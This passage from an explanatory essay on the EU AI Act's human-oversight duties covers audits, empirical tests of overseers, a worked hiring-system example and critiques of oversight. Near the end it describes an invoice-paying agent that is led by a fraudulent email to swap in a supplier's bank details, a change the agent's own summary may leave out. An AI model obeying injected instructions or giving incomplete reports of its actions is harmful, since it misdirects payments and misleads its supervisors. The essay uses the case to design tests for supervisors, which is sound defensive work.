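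The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force cannot exempt itself. But police and border agencies are among the most important users of this technology, so a country that used the exception widely would remove the second reviewer from cases where a mistake can lead to an arrest. Article 26(2) would still require competent oversight, and police could not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

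The Act also requires the system to log which people verified each result. If a match later proves false, the deployer can find out who confirmed it, and over time it could compare reviewers' error rates.

### Guidelines and standards

The Commission could still define "necessary competence" more precisely, since the amended Act provides for guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. Even when final, these guidelines will not bind the courts. So far, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the draft was open for comment until June 23 and could change.

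Technical standards could be more useful in practice, because a provider that follows a harmonised European standard can be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were working on a trustworthiness framework that would cover oversight, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42105 was still a committee draft. Advisori's *Article 14 AI Act*, a consultancy's page for prospective clients, also names EN 18229-1 as an upcoming European standard on oversight. The Omnibus cites late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

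### Checklists and empirical tests

Regulators will need a way to decide whether a company's oversight is good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches at opposite ends of a range.

An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has had adequate training and been told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. Such an audit is quick and cheap, and it can reveal that an employer has no stop procedure, but it does not show whether the overseer would notice a reason to stop the system. It is also hard to know when the checklist is complete, since an auditor could add many more items, such as particular skills and maximum working periods.

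In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect its errors, intervene when necessary and override bad outputs correctly. Researchers can also compare different displays or working conditions. These tests provide direct evidence of effectiveness, but they take time, money and people who know how to run them. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

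Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong. Uber's operator in Tempe had passed every test, so an auditor who ordered a trial only in unclear cases might well have skipped Uber. It would be safer to choose some organisations for testing at random, and to test regularly where a missed error could kill somebody.

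Small companies could share the expense. A provider could run one thorough trial with typical users and publish the results in its instructions. Each deployer would then only have to check whether its staff and working conditions were similar to those in the trial. Langer and colleagues also recommend drawing on meta-analyses of oversight studies.

### Applying both to a hiring system

An employer might use an AI system that recommends whether to reject or advance each job applicant, and have ten recruiters who can overrule it. For a checklist audit, the employer would collect the provider's instructions, the recruiters' training records and a document authorising the recruiters to overrule the system. It would also need to keep any system logs it controls for at least six months and show that it tells applicants about the system.

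For a trial, the employer could take 200 old applications and ask three experienced recruiters to decide the right outcome for each without seeing the system's advice. Each of the ten recruiters would then judge all 200 with a recommendation attached. The recommendation would be wrong for 40 applications, advising rejection for 20 qualified applicants and advancement for 20 unqualified ones. As in a fair mammogram test, different recruiters should get wrong advice on different applications.

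| Requirement | Evidence in the file | Measurement in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system's limits | Training record and quiz score | Share of wrong recommendations corrected, for each kind of error |
| Awareness of automation bias | Signed record of a briefing | How much accuracy falls when the advice is wrong |
| Authority to override | Written permission | Number of overrides, right and wrong |
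| Necessary support | Staffing plan and time allowance | Results at the normal pace, late in the day |

At three minutes per application, the trial would take 100 hours of the ten recruiters' time and 30 hours of the three experts' time. If one recruiter corrected 12 of the 20 wrongful rejections, her true rate could be from about 36 to 81 per cent. If all ten together corrected 120 of 200, the range for the group would be no narrower than about 53 to 67 per cent. A single trial of this size is therefore much better at showing whether the employer's arrangements work than whether a particular recruiter is competent.

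The employer also has to count the correct recommendations that recruiters overturn, since these can outweigh the errors they catch, as in face matching. If the system is wrong about 50 out of 1,000 live applicants, and recruiters correct 60 per cent of these mistakes but overturn 5 per cent of the correct recommendations, the final decisions will contain about 68 mistakes, more than the system made alone. The employer's file could still be complete. The employer might still accept this result if the recruiters prevented the most harmful mistakes, such as rejecting an excellent candidate.

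Discrimination is harder to test in this way. If a system advances 30 per cent of qualified men but only 20 per cent of equally qualified women, a recruiter who judges one application at a time may not notice. Somebody has to compare the totals, and would need about 290 applicants of each sex for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting individual outputs in real time. The employer may need two people with different skills, and should use tables of results rather than individual applications to test the one who watches for discrimination.

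Experts may also disagree about the right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy together. The employer would have to choose a definition before the trial, because otherwise it could pick the one that made its oversight look best.

### The case against relying on human oversight

Some critics doubt that a duty to appoint overseers will protect people at all. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is among the best-known critiques, and Gaube and colleagues cite his work to support the point that people may be unable to oversee AI in some settings. Some errors are too fast, too subtle or too well hidden for anyone to catch, even when the law requires oversight.

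Such a duty could even make matters worse if it persuades an organisation to use a system it would otherwise consider too risky. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews quotes the researcher Johannes Walter, who says too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human checks its work. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A recruiter who has 20 seconds per application and needs a manager's approval for every override would be in this position.

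The provision on automation bias, the only psychological bias that Laux and Ruschemeier found in the Act, is a particularly weak safeguard. Article 14 requires the provider only to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and people can be aware of a bias and still be influenced by it. In face-matching experiments, on-screen labels influenced people who had been told to ignore them. An employer could brief every recruiter on automation bias and still have recruiters who accept nearly everything the system recommends.

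Training may not solve this either. Walter gives the example of judges, who have extensive legal training, and says there is little research on how to improve their use of AI advice. An organisation can therefore comply with a training requirement in good faith without knowing whether the training works.

Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. After an accident, a company could describe whatever it had done as the best possible form of oversight.

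Defenders of the Act can reply that human oversight is only one of its safeguards. Providers also have to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve appropriate accuracy, and Article 14 particularly targets the risks that remain. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Organisations therefore have one less reason to appoint an overseer in name only, since doing so would not exempt them from the high-risk rules.

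A regulator could also enforce the requirements for "authority" and "support" in Article 26(2). The recruiter with 20 seconds per application arguably lacks the necessary support, however good her training. A regulator could ask the employer how often recruiters overrule the system and how long they take, which would be much less work than a full trial. A very low override rate would be a good reason to test the recruiters with planted errors, but it would not prove a violation, because the system might be right nearly every time.

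These replies are a convincing defence of having the duty, but they do not show that it works. The best answer to the critics would be to test whether overseers can catch a system's errors before relying on those overseers. If even well-trained overseers failed under good conditions, the organisation should change the system or stop using it for that purpose, because a stricter entry exam would leave nobody to appoint.

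### Certificates for supervisors of AI agents

There is no official exam, so companies can sell their own courses and certificates. Advisori tells prospective clients that they must set up qualification programmes for oversight staff. This goes further than Article 26(2), which requires competence and training but leaves the method to the deployer. Deployers therefore do not have to buy a certificate, and buying one does not guarantee that they comply.

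Airports and breast-screening services have compared test scores with live results. Similar published evidence is hard to find for certificates for people who supervise office systems or AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. A seller could produce it by giving the course to a randomly chosen half of a company's staff and planting errors in everyone's work some months later. The seller would need at least 150 or so planted errors in each group, or ten each for 15 people, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 60 to 75 per cent. Satisfaction surveys and pass rates would not be a substitute, since most trainees on an ineffective face-matching course believed they had improved.

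Suppose an agent that pays invoices replaces a supplier's bank details, at step 23 of 40, with those in a fraudulent email. A multiple-choice exam would show only that the supervisor knows such fraud exists, so she needs a simulated task in which she has to notice the change and stop the agent before it sends the money. The examiner should show her what she would see at work. If that is only the agent's own summary, the change may not appear in it. The test should also include some legitimate changes of bank details.

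The Omnibus treats agents as a technology that needs expert assessment. Its new list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems includes a category covering "Agentic AI", but it creates no matching qualification for the people who supervise agents. Many office agents may not be high-risk, in which case only the weaker literacy duty would cover their supervisors. However, a company that sets a general-purpose agent to sift CVs may become the provider of a high-risk system, with Article 14's design duties as well as the deployer's duty to find a competent overseer.
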